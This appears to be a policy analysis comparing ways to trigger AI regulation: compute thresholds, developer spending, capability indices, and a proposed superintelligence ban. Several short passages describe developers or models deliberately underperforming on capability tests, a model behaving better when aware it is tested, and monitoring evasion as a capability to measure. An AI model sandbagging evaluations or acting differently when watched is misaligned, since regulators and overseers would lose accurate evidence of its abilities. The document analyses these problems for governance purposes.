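The main weakness of a moving threshold is that it depends on the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. One company's run can also change another company's duties. Suppose the largest run is 3 × 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 is covered. A competitor then finishes a run of 10^27. At the next update the threshold rises to 10^26, and a new model identical to the first is exempt, though it is just as dangerous. A moving threshold therefore suits a legislature that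 wants to watch the newest models, but not one concerned with a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help an amateur make a weapon.

It also still measures compute, so it misses models whose developers need unusually little. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting repeated computations, abandoned branches of development and the "teacher" models used in distillation. Otherwise, the paper argues, developers could leave out large parts of their work. Counting teacher models would fix much of the distillation problem, but a company that is more efficient than its rivals would still fall below the threshold.

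### A trigger based on the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

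The best argument for a rule that covers large developers is that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics because it worked through problems at length before answering. It almost certainly took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Such a rule would have covered it simply because OpenAI made it.

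Such a rule can also address dangers that have little to do with any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security systems. The rule would also spare everyone from deciding when an updated model counts as a new one, since the company could report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or running. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of something the bank does. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

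California's SB 53 already uses revenue to decide which companies have the heavier duties, but most of those duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a halfway option, in which training even one model above that threshold would give a company duties covering all its risky activities. This would have closed most of the gap that Anthropic's disclosure exposed, assuming that at least one Claude model is above the threshold.

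The main weakness of a spending trigger is that it misses a dangerous model from a company that spends little. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier for the European threshold, a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations costs about $56 million. A company could pay for 17 of those in a year and stay below $1 billion, though salaries and experiments would use up some of the room under that limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to that problem.

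They are less worried that companies would split themselves up to stay below the limit. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that a split would be obvious. This seems right. Deciding what counts as AI research is harder. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, faced the same problem in defining which work a limit on AI progress should cover. They point out that the simplest robust definition is everything an AI company does, and that any narrower one requires judging where safety or product work ends. A spending trigger could use a definition close to the simplest one, because covering a few extra large companies does little harm if the basic duty is to report.

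### A trigger based on measured capability

Legislators could instead test what a model can do. Kaplan's paper of December 4, 2026, which disclosed the figures on Claude's training compute, discusses what to measure. The paper is about limits AI companies might adopt to slow themselves down, but a legislature could use the same measures.

Kaplan was replying to a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to base limits partly on perplexity, a way of expressing a model's pretraining loss. But reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the paper.

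| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score on Anthropic's scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan adds that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. A limit on pretraining alone might also push companies into heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Anthropic's larger models also showed less misaligned behavior in automated tests than smaller ones trained alongside them. But that comparison covers only four models, and the one with the best result was the most aware of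 being tested.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

For overall capability, Kaplan suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's testing, explains that it uses item response theory, a statistical method that also underlies many school exams. The method estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, on the same scale. In a standard version, the model's expected score on the benchmark is

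1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 73%. Because the scale is shared, evaluators can compare two models that have taken different tests.

A law could then apply to any model that scores, for example, 150 or more. Unlike a compute threshold, this rule would not become outdated as training becomes more efficient, because it would still cover a model that reached 150 with a tenth of the computation. The number of covered models would grow, but only because more models had reached that level of ability.

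Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so a ten-point gain may mean much more in one part of a scale than in another. This is a serious problem for measuring how fast AI is improving, but it matters less for a trigger, which only needs higher scores to mean more capable models. A bigger difficulty is that a single score doesn't show what a model is good at. Two models could both score 150 when only one knows enough virology to be dangerous, so a combined score is better for choosing which models to test further than for deciding which safeguards they need.

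The index also needs a steady supply of hard benchmarks. In the example above, a model 50 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 99.3% and one 60 points above scores 99.8%. A few badly written questions could hide that difference. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that test makers are already struggling to keep up. New benchmarks can also change existing scores, so a law would have to specify one version of the index or let somebody update the threshold.

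### Who runs the tests, and whether a developer could fail them on purpose

Epoch AI says Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on private benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. In Kaplan's charts, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. But 机器之心 points out that Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones, which might explain the whole gap. A legal trigger would need one independent body to test every company's models the same way.

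That body would also need access before release. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November, nearly seven points above any model it had released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound.

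Giving an outside assessor access to a company's evidence doesn't by itself let the public check the results. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). If a law used Kaplan's third measure, the regulator would need a right to see such evidence, even if only in confidence.

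Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the more basic objection that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. A developer might also test for the ability and deliberately do badly. Kaplan thinks a capability score is harder to manipulate this way than loss, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor could catch the lie.

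That is only partly reassuring, since there are easier ways to get a low score. A company could give the model less time to think, or test it before the last round of training. Safeguards can also lower a score without changing the model. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, its score on one debugging benchmark fell from 86.2 to 25.9. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) explains that a new safety filter had sent nine of the twelve tasks to a different model, and the benchmark counted each of these as zero. An official test would therefore have to bypass the filters and let the evaluators choose the settings. Even then, a model that recognizes a test might hold back on its own.

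### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban some AI systems outright, regardless of how much computation they took or who made them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a wide variety of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

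Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

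The case for such a ban is that it targets the danger itself, so developers can't avoid it by training more efficiently or spending less. If a system could overthrow a government, requiring its developer to publish a safety report would be far too weak a response. The bill's sponsors compare its prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill.

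The bill's main weakness is how it defines superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, published in the magazine Reason in November 2026, argued that the bill would reach existing systems and noted that it also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits. The criticism looks right for the first definition. "Match" is a much lower bar than "exceed", and the summary doesn't specify whether the human is an average adult or a leading expert. Today's chatbots arguably match an average adult at translation, programming, school mathematics and summarizing contracts, which could well count as a wide variety of tasks. The second definition is much narrower, but it would be very difficult to prove that a system meets it without letting the system try.

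A vague trigger is tolerable for a reporting duty but much harder to defend when the penalty is 20 years in prison. A developer would need to know before training whether the finished model would be illegal. The pause also has no end date, so it would continue if Congress created the agency but gave it too little money to write the rules.

In September, before the midterm elections, Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass. In November, according to Reason, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would prohibit an activity instead of a level of intelligence, which should make it easier to define. But AI already does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so someone would still have to decide how much to allow.

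### One developer under all four proposals

If a company with high research spending used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model that matched the best model of its day, the EU's threshold would cover the model but California's would not.

| Proposed trigger | Does it cover this developer? | Facts still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Yes, if the largest run took no more than 5 × 10^26 operations | The size of the largest run |
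| More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes, if "high" means more than $1 billion | The company's accounts, and which spending counts |
| Capability score | Yes, if the threshold is no higher than the best models' score | The threshold, and a score from tests the company did not control |
| Ban on listed traits | Perhaps | Whether the model matches human performance broadly enough, could help disempower humanity or has a precursor trait |

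The exact compute figure doesn't settle any of these cases by itself. The spending trigger is the easiest to apply, because the company knows its budget before training starts and an auditor can check it. The capability trigger fits this model best, but nobody can apply it until there is something to test. The company is least able to tell whether it is violating the ban, which carries the heaviest penalty.

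The spending and capability triggers would work better together. If high spending brought a company under the rules and gave evaluators access to its models, the company could no longer escape the rules by not testing for dangerous abilities. The test results could then determine which models need stronger safeguards.

This combination would still not cover the same model from a company that spent only $300 million a year, because no evaluator would have a right to test it. A low compute threshold like the EU's is worth keeping as a backup because it would cover that company, but it would not cover one that trained a model as good as the best with 5 × 10^24 operations. To cover that second company, a regulator would need the power to test a model because of what it appears able to do, as the European Commission can when it designates a model below the threshold.
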